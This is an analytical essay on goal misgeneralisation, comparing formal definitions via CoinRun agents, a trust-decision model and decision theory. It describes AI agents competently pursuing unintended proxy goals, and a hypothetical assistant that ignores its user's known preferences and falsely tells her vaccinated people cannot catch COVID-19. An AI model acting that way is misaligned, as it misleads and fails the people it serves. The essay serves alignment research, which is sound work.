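# Wrong Goal or Outdated Belief: Diagnosing Failures After Distribution Shift

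## A wrong goal or an outdated belief: the question and its terms

A person or an AI system that learned to act well in one environment can act badly in another. Machine-learning researchers call this change of environment a *distribution shift*. Bad behaviour after a shift can come from a wrong goal, or from a sound goal combined with beliefs that fitted the old environment but not the new one. Both faults can produce exactly the same actions, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

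A woman who grew up where strangers often cheat moves to a society where they rarely do, but she still won't pay a tradesman in advance or lend a tool to someone she has just met. Perhaps avoiding strangers has become a goal of hers, and she would keep her distance even from people she knew to be honest. Or perhaps, like everyone around her, she wants to benefit from dealing with others without being cheated, but she overestimates how often strangers cheat.

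Here, a *goal* is what someone's behaviour is directed at. A *belief* is what she takes to be true or probable about her environment, including the other people in it. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* matches the pair to the two ingredients of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. Beliefs correspond roughly to the theory's probability distribution, and values to its utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. The match is only rough because real minds and trained networks need not divide so neatly, though the newcomer's goal and beliefs are easy to write down separately.

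### The trust rule

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), treated the decision to trust as a bet. In one of his examples, a yard in Amsterdam would not release a Norwegian shipowner's ship, and a London merchant banker committed £200,000 to the shipowner over the telephone, with no contract. The banker had to weigh how much he might lose, how much he might gain, and how likely the shipowner was to repay.

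Call the gain *g* if the other person honours the trust, the loss *l* if he betrays it, and the believed probability that he honours it *p*. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives a threshold. Trust when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Coleman wrote the same condition as a comparison of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) > *l*/*g*. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. A banker who could lose £200,000 and expected to earn, say, £2,000 would need to be more than 99% sure that the man was trustworthy.

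Suppose the newcomer has equal stakes, *g* = *l* = 1, so her threshold is 0.5. Strangers honoured trust 30% of the time where she grew up, and she still believes *p* = 0.3. She expects to lose 0.4 on average each time she trusts a stranger (0.3 − 0.7), so she refuses. In her new home the true rate is 0.8, and she would gain 0.6 on average (0.8 − 0.2). Her goal is ordinary and her decision rule is right, but her estimate of *p* is out of date.

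A different person could refuse in the same way while knowing the true rate. She might dislike dealing with strangers for its own sake, which lowers the value of each dealing to her by *c*. At *p* = 0.8, she refuses whenever *c* is greater than 0.6. If *c* is greater than 1, she refuses even a stranger she is certain is honest. A third person might not share this dislike but have more to lose. Once *l* is more than four times *g*, the threshold passes 0.8 and refusing is sensible. Someone who sees only one refusal cannot tell which of these numbers led to it.

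In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, Harvey James (2001) criticises Coleman's later version of the model for taking the probability *p* as given. Although *p* represents the truster's subjective judgement, the model doesn't explain how she arrives at it or how information changes it. The newcomer's history explains where her *p* came from. She arrived with a *prior*, a probability she held before she had any evidence about her new neighbours. It is an *outdated prior* because it fitted the old environment but is wrong in the new one.

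A person's probabilities are *calibrated* when things she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The newcomer was well calibrated before she moved. Her belief is now *miscalibrated*, because she gives strangers a 30% chance of being honest, and they turn out honest 80% of the time. A belief can also be miscalibrated without ever having been accurate anywhere, for instance if she had picked it up from crime novels. Calling a belief an outdated prior therefore implies both that it is miscalibrated now and that it was once reasonable.

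### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known counterpart in AI comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers train agents to play it by *reinforcement learning*. The agent acts and receives a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that it receives more reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the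 coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, since it was given only for getting the coin. But during training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end took the same actions, so the reward did not favor either goal. The newcomer's upbringing had the same defect, because where most strangers cheat, "avoid strangers" and "avoid being cheated" usually lead to the same refusals.

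Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the goal that the designers meant and the reward expressed, from the *behavioural objective*, the goal that the agent appears to pursue. They conclude that the CoinRun agent learned to move right rather than to move to the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal similarly, as "go to the end of the level". Both works treat the result as *goal misgeneralisation*, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations.

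The agent may want to reach the end of the level, or it may want the coin and expect to find it there. Langosco and colleagues write at one point that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" when it lies elsewhere. This would be a mistake about the world, and an agent could make it even if it had exactly the goal its designers intended.

Psychologists have a standard experiment for this kind of mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which tests whether a neural network can learn to model other agents, describes the classic version. An observer watches someone leave a desired object in one place, and the object is then moved without that person seeing it. If the person goes back to the old place, the natural conclusion is that she falsely believes the object is still there, not that she wanted the place itself all along.

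CoinRun differs from that experiment in an important way, because the agent receives the screen as pixels and the coin can be in plain view as it goes past. A stranger's honesty is not visible in the same way. Anyone who favours the belief reading of CoinRun therefore has to explain why the agent passes a visible coin. Perhaps the network does not recognise the coin as the source of reward, or what it learned about position overrides what it sees. Such an explanation is needed but not absurd, since people also overlook things in plain view when they are sure those things are somewhere else.

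For now, "wants" and "expects" are shorthand when applied to the agent. The CoinRun agent has a *model-free policy*, which is trained by reward alone and has no built-in *world model*, an internal representation of how the environment works that can be used to predict the results of actions. Such a policy may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief as distinct from a goal, in which case the question about the coin has no answer.

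### Means and ends

An *instrumental goal* is something a person pursues only because she believes it leads to something else, and a *terminal goal* is something she pursues for its own sake. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a drive to the supermarket for chocolate. The driver wants to have her car keys, be in the car and head south. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, all three wants disappear at once, but she still wants chocolate.

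The essay also gives a small formal model in which a decision-maker has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. She picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a woman's sister has a dangerous infection, and the woman assigns utility 1 to her sister's survival and 0 to her death. She believes the chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities, so she chooses penicillin. She assigns utilities only to survival and death, so penicillin's whole value comes from the probabilities. If she came to believe that penicillin caused the disease, she would fight to keep it away from her sister, even though her utilities had not changed.

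The two accounts of the newcomer therefore predict different responses if she becomes convinced that eight strangers in ten are honest. If avoiding strangers was an instrumental goal based on the belief that they cheat, she should drop it and begin to trust them, because her *p* has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5. If avoidance is a terminal goal, she can accept the new figure and still refuse. Likewise, a CoinRun agent that ran to the right only to get the coin should stop doing so once it registers that the coin is somewhere else.

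The prediction concerns what an orderly decision-maker *should* do, but two things complicate it. A terminal goal can survive the correction of a belief and still be outweighed by something more important. In the essay's example, a woman would let her sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, even though she still values her sister's life for its own sake. An instrumental goal can also persist after the reason for it has gone, because people store such goals as shortcuts to avoid working out every consequence afresh.

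A means can also turn into an end. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanies the paper by Shah and colleagues, describes an experiment that came from this idea. If a task requires a system to gather information, the system might learn to value gathering information for its own sake. Similarly, the newcomer's avoidance of strangers may have begun as a precaution based on an accurate belief and become, over twenty years, something she would miss if she gave it up. If so, knowing how she came to avoid strangers would not be enough to tell whether she now does it as a precaution or for its own sake.

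### Habit and incompetence

The newcomer might also refuse out of habit, saying no to a request for help before she has considered either the odds or her own wishes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish "agents", whose behaviour is directed at a goal, from "devices", which respond to what they observe with no goal involved. A habit is a device in this sense. It makes the test by correction less decisive, because a habit can outlast the correction of a belief just as a terminal goal can. Effort should help tell the two apart, since a woman who wants to avoid strangers will take a longer route home to do it, which someone who only has the habit of saying no will not do.

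A *capability failure* is incompetent behaviour after a shift, directed at no recognisable goal. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues show one in CoinRun, caused by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. In their experiments, they counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. The human equivalent would be a newcomer who is willing to trust and right about the odds, but whose dealings fail because she understands too little of the local language and customs.

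In the original CoinRun result, the agent gets past the obstacles perfectly well, so its failure is not due to incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on a proxy goal, which correlated with the true goal in training but was never part of the reward. Agents that did badly on the true goal kept enough skill to pursue the proxy, and the paper treats this as evidence of goal misgeneralisation. This score can rule out plain incompetence, but it cannot distinguish a wrong goal from an outdated belief, because an agent that headed for the proxy believing the true goal was there would score just as well.

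### Why the diagnosis matters

Designers can rarely avoid the problem by preventing shifts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) points out that the real world contains other people, other machines and mechanical wear that controlled training leaves out. Designers also cannot yet predict what a system will do after a shift. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still lack a predictive understanding of how such unwanted behaviour arises in systems trained in several stages.

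The choice of remedy therefore depends on the diagnosis, and a wrong choice can do harm. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one to predict the results of its actions and one to score those results. Better predictions will usually make such an agent more competent, but if the scoring part is biased, they may also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal. In other designs, more accurate beliefs help with both problems. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false estimates makes these agents less likely to favour bad targets and less likely to fail at good ones.

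When people judge each other, the more common error may be to blame the goal too quickly. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that in angry arguments, people who share values but disagree about facts often decide that their opponents must be sociopaths. A neighbour makes the same mistake if he takes the newcomer's refusals for hostility when she is only relying on an outdated estimate of how likely people are to keep their word. He is then unlikely to offer her the evidence she needs that people here do keep their word.

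## What the definitions of goal misgeneralisation count

Researchers have published several formal definitions of goal misgeneralisation that differ in what they measure. We can compare how they treat false beliefs using a single imaginary agent that plays CoinRun, wants the coin, and is certain that the coin lies at the right-hand end of the level. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a probability of exactly 1 stays at 1, so nothing on the screen can change the agent's mind. If a coin appears halfway along, the agent takes it for decoration and keeps running.

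We can call this agent the mistaken coin-seeker, and an agent that just wants to reach the end of the level an edge-seeker. The two agents make the same moves on every level.

### Agents, devices and a missing term

Langosco and colleagues start from the path that a policy takes through its environment and compare two explanations of it. Perhaps the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. Its probability is then an average over all the reward functions that the agent might have been pursuing:

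P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | *R*) × P(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

Or perhaps the path came from a device, which follows a fixed rule *d* and has no goal:

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | *d*) × P(*d*), summed over rules *d*

P(*R*) and P(*d*) are the observer's priors over reward functions and rules. Under the paper's Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the test environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward functions the agent was probably pursuing.

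The researchers tested the definition with scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid. For goal misgeneralisation, they moved the goal to a random square and drew the shortest path to its old location. For a capability failure, they let the path wander at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the one route that the policy had memorised. Under the definition, the probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for the misgeneralising path and 0.0674 for the capability failure. The definition therefore separates purposeful failure from aimless failure, as the researchers intended.

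The check cannot separate a wrong goal from a false belief. Its candidate reward functions were one for each accessible square and one for the goal's true position. Apart from the reward function, the calculation varied only how often the agent moved at random. An agent that wants to reach the goal but thinks the goal hasn't moved would also take the shortest path to the old square, and the agent mixture has no term for such an agent.

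Suppose an agent runs past a visible coin to the end of the level, and that agents act on their goals and beliefs 99% of the time. An observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want the coin or the end, and assumes, rather than infers, that it knows where the coin is. The run has probability 0.01 if the agent wants the coin and 0.99 if it wants the end, so the observer becomes 99% sure that it wants the end.

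If the observer also gives even odds that the agent believes the coin is at the end whatever the screen shows, three of the four combinations of goal and belief predict the run with probability 0.99. The probability that the agent wants the end is then only about 66%, and nearly all the rest is the probability that it wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is. Even odds are generous for such a strange belief, and a lower prior would move the first figure back towards 99%. But an observer who holds the true environment fixed gives the belief a probability of zero, not just a low one, so an agent that does hold the belief can only appear in his results as having a different goal.

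Under Definition 2.1, the mistaken coin-seeker is therefore a case of goal misgeneralisation, since its reward is low and its path looks purposeful. This fits poorly with another remark in the paper, that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and goals to understanding the reward. A coin's position is strictly part of the game's state rather than its dynamics, but it is certainly not part of the reward, so by that remark the coin-seeker's mistake is a failure of capabilities.

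Langosco and colleagues mention that P(path | *R*) could also be obtained by training an agent on *R* and recording what it does. An agent trained on the coin reward in the original levels would run to the right, as the real agent did, so the observer could no longer rule out the coin as the real agent's goal. They consider this calculation intractable in practice. They also concede that useful priors over objectives are hard to define and that the mixtures quickly become impractical to compute in large environments.

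### What quick tuning can bring out

*Goal Misgeneralization* defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or giving the model a little more training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

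The paper states explicitly that a model can have a goal without representing it internally or having any "desire" to pursue it. A goal in this sense is a fit between the model's behaviour and a setting, so one model can have several goals at once, and different goals in different settings.

Langosco and colleagues do not require the agent to be capable of the intended goal. Adding this requirement oddly makes the classification of the mistaken coin-seeker's failure depend on how hard its false belief is to remove. Evidence can't change the agent's certainty, but tuning might, because it alters the network itself. If a little training on levels with coins in other places is enough to remove the belief, the agent was capable of getting the coin all along, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. If only training from scratch would remove the belief, the agent lacked the capability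 and its failure doesn't count. The definition therefore groups the most easily corrected false beliefs with wrong goals.

The paper gives a numerical example of this, in which a flight-booking assistant scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, especially stops. The assistant learns from two past bookings, and in both she took a non-stop night flight because the alternatives had a stop. It settles on weights of 1, −5 and 2, which predict both choices perfectly, and then books her an expensive night flight. In the paper's example, quick tuning means changing the weights directly.

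In their version, the assistant always has the right facts about the flights, so any error must lie in the weights. Suppose instead that it has Alice's true weights, but the airlines have since swapped their day and night departures and it still uses the old timetable. It will book night flights, believing they are day flights. An engineer could make it book correctly by changing the night weight from −3 to +3, so it passes the capability test. Without that change, it books like an assistant that prefers night flights. The definition therefore counts this as goal misgeneralisation, although the weights were right from the start. The engineer's repair would also make a correct weight wrong, and once someone updated the timetable, the assistant would start choosing night flights.

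### Maximising another reward

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a more compact definition. Let *R* be the true reward. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is another reward function *R′* such that:

- in the training environments, the agent behaves approximately like a policy that maximises *R′*, and also like one that maximises *R*;
- in the test environments, it still behaves approximately like a policy that maximises *R′*, but not like one that maximises *R*.

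For CoinRun, *R′* gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. The mistaken coin-seeker meets both conditions. The definition compares its behaviour with the behaviour that would do best in the real environments, so what the agent expected to find there does not affect the result.

In the paper's experiments, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% scored by a simple script that moved and jumped to the right. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it was clearly following *R′*. The behaviour is good evidence that the agent was not responding to the visible coin, but an agent that wanted the coin and was certain it was at the wall would jump there too.

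Taken literally, the definition also covers capability failures, because it places no limit on *R′*. For any policy that always does the same thing in the same state, someone can write a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. An agent that did well in training but now gets stuck in a corner is maximising a reward for standing in that corner. The accompanying text excludes such cases by requiring the agent to keep acting capably. The definition by Langosco and colleagues excludes them mathematically, through its comparison with devices.

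### A true model and a subjective model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralisation in a framework that does represent beliefs, and uses that framework to prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI system. It describes an environment with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what influences what. The agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards have separate nodes. One diagram records how the environment works, and another records how the agent believes it works. A distribution shift is a change in how some variables behave, such as the coin's position.

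They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both on every training distribution. CoinRun's original levels are ambiguous in this way between getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent is *robustly capable* with respect to a goal, on some set of distributions, if its policy is the best possible for that goal on each of them. Under their Definition 9, an agent goal misgeneralises on new distributions if:

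- on the training distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to the training objective;
- on the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other goal, but does very badly by the training objective.

Lemma 1 shows that, under this definition, training may produce an agent that goal misgeneralises if three conditions hold. First, training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Second, the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another goal. Third, under some shift, every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly by the training objective. The proof uses an agent that pursues the other goal perfectly under every shift. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also perfect by the training objective throughout training, so training may produce it, and it fails only after the shift.

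The lemma shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible but doesn't give its probability. In practice, a training method may favour one goal over another even when both would earn the same reward. The same argument applies to beliefs. In CoinRun's original levels, an agent does equally well whether it believes "the coin is where the screen shows it" or "the coin is always at the right-hand end". A training method that doesn't favour one equally successful agent over another may therefore produce a coin-seeker with the mistaken second belief just as easily as an edge-seeker.

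Definition 9 seems at first to exclude the mistaken coin-seeker. Friedl and colleagues write in their proof that robust capability "all but guarantees" a correct model of the environment. They rely on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that the closer an agent comes to acting optimally under every shift, the more accurate its model of the environment must be. If every agent that meets the definition had a correct model, none could go past the coin because of a false belief.

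The guarantee doesn't extend that far, because the theorem concerns performance under every shift, whereas Definition 9 requires optimal behaviour only on the training distributions and the new ones in question. The theorem also requires the agent's utility to depend on the world in a suitable way, but the coin's position doesn't affect how well an agent reaches the right-hand end, so an agent can do that perfectly whatever it believes about the coin. Finally, the theorem covers single decisions that affect only the payoff, while a CoinRun agent makes a long series of moves that change its situation. Other researchers have only partly extended the theorem to such decisions.

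The mistaken coin-seeker therefore meets both conditions of Definition 9, provided that the framework can describe it. Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never wrong about what it observes. This assumption rules out the mistaken coin-seeker if the agent observes the coin's position directly, but not if it observes only pixels and has to infer the position. Their formal agent also receives each shift as an input and returns a policy for it, which poorly describes an agent with an outdated prior, whose problem is that it hasn't noticed the shift.

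Friedl and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a football referee wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disregards them and rules it offside. Friedl and colleagues attribute his mistake to a failure of capability, since he had all the information he needed. He wants to make the right call just as the mistaken coin-seeker wants the coin, so by the same reasoning the coin-seeker's failure is one of capability, even though it is goal misgeneralisation under their definition.

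### Whether false beliefs should count

There is a good case for a purely behavioural definition, because an observer can identify the failure from recordings alone. On the test levels, the mistaken coin-seeker and the edge-seeker do equally badly. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found that the published examples conclusively showed only behavioural goal misgeneralisation, because researchers could not tell what goal, if any, a system had learned. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, said in an interview for the review that the name was "maybe more as a shorthand" and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. But Hadshar also suggests that the contrast between behavioural and actual goal misgeneralisation may be misplaced, since a capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned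 whatever is happening inside it.

That reply is right about the harm on the test levels, but it is weaker once the agent learns something new. If an agent seeks coins but is wrong about where they are, it will collect them once it is corrected. An agent that seeks the edge of the level will keep running even after it learns where the coins are. Using the same name for both failures doesn't help us predict which behaviour to expect.

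A broad definition can also distort the evidence. In the forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares worries that people who lump different failures together will dismiss them all as a "skill issue" that smarter systems won't have. He distinguishes a system that pursues a distorted concept of happiness from one that never pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of drives that happened to produce it during training. He argues that a system could understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness and still not care about it.

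But the dismissal is roughly right for the mistaken coin-seeker, because better knowledge would fix its failure. If developers count both kinds of failure together, they might find that goal misgeneralisation becomes rarer as their models become more capable, even though the whole improvement comes from corrected beliefs and wrong goals are as common as before. This seems a stronger reason to separate the two kinds than conceptual tidiness.

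Soares also objects to the word "misgeneralisation". He argues that primates who invented condoms did not wrongly extend a concept of genetic fitness to new circumstances, because they had never been pursuing that concept. A commenter replied that "generalisation" need only mean that a system learned in some situations and acted in others, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's verdict, not the system's. The word is harmless on that reading, but it covers every kind of unwanted behaviour after a shift. On Soares's stricter reading, it suits the mistaken coin-seeker better than the edge-seeker, because the coin-seeker has extended a regularity from its training levels to levels where it doesn't hold, and has failed by its own standards.

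In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper by Langosco and colleagues called its definition "flawed in many ways". An agent's internal goal might concern things outside the environment over which the reward function is defined, and extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is questionable in any case. The co-author knew of no alternative without similarly serious flaws.

Existing labels for the same system can also conflict. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists the classifier's goal as detecting rulers. Hadshar uses this example to show that a wrong goal can look like incompetence, since the classifier fails to predict malignancy on more varied images. One could just as naturally say that the classifier has an outdated belief about what rulers indicate.

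### An amended definition

A definition can keep the behavioural conditions and add one about beliefs. An agent goal misgeneralises after a distribution shift if:

1. in training, it did well by the intended objective, which the reward expressed correctly;
2. after the shift, it does badly by the intended objective while competently pursuing another goal, one that an observer can state without merely listing the agent's actions;
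3. it would still do badly by the intended objective if it had correct beliefs about the new environment and kept its own goal.

Let π(*G*, *B*) be the policy that best serves goal *G* given beliefs *B*, and let *B*\* be the true beliefs. Under the condition about beliefs, an agent with goal *G* counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation only if π(*G*, *B*\*) performs badly on the intended objective. The definition therefore excludes the mistaken coin-seeker, which would collect the coin if it knew where the coin was, but includes the edge-seeker, which would run past the coin even with true beliefs.

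The test is whether correcting the agent's beliefs would correct its behaviour. Requiring that its actual beliefs be correct would be simpler, but would exclude an edge-seeker with a false belief about something irrelevant, such as how many levels the game has.

Some of the more worrying cases in the literature already meet this condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It continues to book restaurants although it knows that she now prefers video calls, and it tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. The paper's definition doesn't require the assistant to know what Alice prefers, but if it didn't know, it would merely be out of date.

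With the amendment, recordings of behaviour are no longer enough, because someone has to read the agent's beliefs or change them and watch what happens. Changing only the beliefs is difficult. The engineer who reversed the night weight, for example, got the right bookings by altering the wrong part. The condition also assumes that the agent has a goal and beliefs that can vary separately. If a model-free policy has no such parts, its failure is best described as behavioural goal misgeneralisation, with no claim about what caused it.

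Beliefs about the objective itself are harder to classify. Suppose an agent wants to do whatever its designers intend, but wrongly believes they intend it to reach the end of the level. It would go for the coin if that belief were corrected, so its failure is not goal misgeneralisation under the amended definition, though many people would say it had learned the wrong goal. The definition could disregard beliefs about what the designers intend. But for an assistant that serves people, what they want is one of the most important facts about its environment, so any line between beliefs about the objective and beliefs about the environment will be partly a matter of choice.

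The amendment could also give developers an excuse when their system does damage, because they could claim that it had the right goal but a false belief. It is safer to apply the behavioural label first and withdraw it only when there is evidence that correcting the belief corrects the behaviour.

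## Why behaviour alone may not settle the question

To show that an agent failed because of a false belief, an observer needs evidence of what the agent believes, and often the only evidence is its behaviour. Expected utility multiplies values by probabilities, so a change in the values can cancel a change in the probabilities and leave the agent's choices unchanged.

Take the newcomer again, with equal stakes of *g* = *l* = 1. This time, let *c* be an extra cost that she bears only when someone betrays her, such as the humiliation of having been taken for a fool. She values trusting a stranger at

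*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × (*l* + *c*)

and refuses whenever this is negative. Person A believes that 30% of strangers honour trust, and betrayal costs her nothing beyond the money. Person B knows that the true rate is 80%, but betrayal is dreadful for her, with *c* = 5.

- Person A values trusting at 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4.
- Person B values trusting at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4.

A and B both refuse, and each would pay up to 0.4 to get out of a dealing that someone had forced on her. Even an exact measure of how strongly they object would not distinguish them, although A has an outdated prior and B is right about her neighbours but has unusual values.

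An observer who knows that a woman values trusting at −0.4 can choose almost any belief *p* for her and then solve for the added dislike of being cheated that fits, which is *c* = (2*p* − 0.6)/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.8, and if *p* is 0.9, *c* is 12. If *p* is below 0.3, *c* is negative, so losing money to a cheat would have to bother her less than losing it in some other way.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state of the world

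The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory seems to offer a way to separate a person's beliefs from her goals using only her behaviour. Savage describes her by her choices among *acts*, each of which has a consequence in each possible state of the world. If her choices satisfy his axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and the axioms allow only one set of probabilities that fits her choices. An observer can then infer her beliefs from her bets. For example, if she prefers a bet that pays £10 when it rains to one that pays £10 when it is dry, she thinks rain is more likely.

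The inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both states. If the prize is an umbrella, she may prefer to win it in the event of rain even though she expects dry weather. Economists call a utility that varies in this way *state-dependent*. Once an observer allows for it, he can multiply the probability of each state *s* by any positive number *k*(*s*) and divide the utilities in that state by the same number:

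P(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) = [*k*(*s*) × P(*s*)] × [*u*(*x*, *s*) / *k*(*s*)]

As long as the new probabilities add up to 1, every act keeps its expected utility, so the person's choices stay the same.

We can use this to construct a Person C, who is harder to tell from A than B is. C also believes the true rate of 80%, but she weights each unit gained from an honest stranger by only 0.375 and each unit lost to a cheat by 3.5. She therefore values trusting at 0.8 × 0.375 × *g* − 0.2 × 3.5 × *l* = 0.3*g* − 0.7*l*, which is the same as A's valuation at any stakes.

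| Person | Believed rate of honesty | Value of trusting when *g* = 1, *l* = 1 | Value of trusting when *g* = 2, *l* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 80% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 80% | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Doubling the gain distinguishes B from A, but neither changing the stakes nor adding evidence about a particular stranger will distinguish C from A. Suppose he brings a reference that honest people are three times as likely as cheats to have. This triples each woman's odds that he is honest, from 3:7 to 9:7 for A and from 4:1 to 12:1 for C. Both now trust him if 9*g* is greater than 7*l*, and otherwise both refuse.

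The economists Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms within Savage's framework for people whose utilities depend on events, but these axioms do not determine unique probabilities. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* reaches the same conclusion about "games against nature", in which a person cannot influence which state occurs. A theorist can recover unique probabilities by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this assumption gives up a great deal of generality, and that mathematical elegance is a poor reason to impose it.

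The assumption also leaves open what counts as the same prize. Suppose a dollar will be worth either one euro or two, and someone is indifferent between winning €1 if it is worth one and winning €1 if it is worth two. If euros have a constant value for her, she thinks the two events are equally likely. If dollars have a constant value instead, she is indifferent between $1 in the first event and 50 cents in the second, so she gives the first a probability of only one third. Describing consequences in more detail doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, "losing money to a cheat" can't happen if the stranger is honest, so no real bet offers that consequence in both states.

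### Extra data that would fix the probabilities

The economist Jacques Drèze printed Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) as an appendix to his essay on state-dependent preferences. Drèze's approach uses situations with *moral hazard*, in which a person changes the odds through conduct that the observer may not see. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* represents such a person with a set of probability distributions over the states instead of a single distribution.

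To see why influence helps, suppose that A and C each have to deal with a stranger and can buy a contract that makes betrayal ten percentage points less likely. A values an honoured dealing 2 more than a betrayal, so the contract is worth 0.2 to her. For C, the difference is 3.875, so the contract is worth about 0.39. What they will pay therefore reveals how much each cares about the outcome, provided that the observer knows how effective they think the contract is. If A thought it made betrayal 19 points less likely, she would pay about as much as C. Without that knowledge, the observer faces the same ambiguity between probability and value as before, except that the unknown belief is now about contracts instead of strangers.

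Karni and Schmeidler instead use hypothetical preferences. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, which generalises their result, adds a second ranking, of lotteries that specify both the state and the prize. An observer might ask the newcomer to imagine a coin toss. On heads, the stranger is honest and she gains one unit, and on tails, he cheats and she loses one. A values this lottery at 0 and C values it at about −1.56. The lottery fixes the odds, so a woman's own estimate of the stranger's honesty does not affect her answer. Once the observer knows her utilities, he can infer her probabilities from her ordinary choices. However, she has to rank lotteries that contradict her beliefs, and the observer will usually have to rely on what she says she would choose.

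Splitting behaviour incorrectly into beliefs and goals matters in practice even if the split predicts past choices perfectly. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, analyse a principal, such as an employer, who designs an incentive contract around the wrong probabilities and utilities for the other party. The contract can lead that party to act against the principal's interest. The errors in the probabilities and utilities cancel as long as the odds are fixed, but may not once the other party can change the odds.

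### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally, perhaps with random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows her complete policy and has to split it into a reward function and a planner.

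Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no method of inference can work without assumptions. A machine that tried to help a person could then do serious harm, because whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

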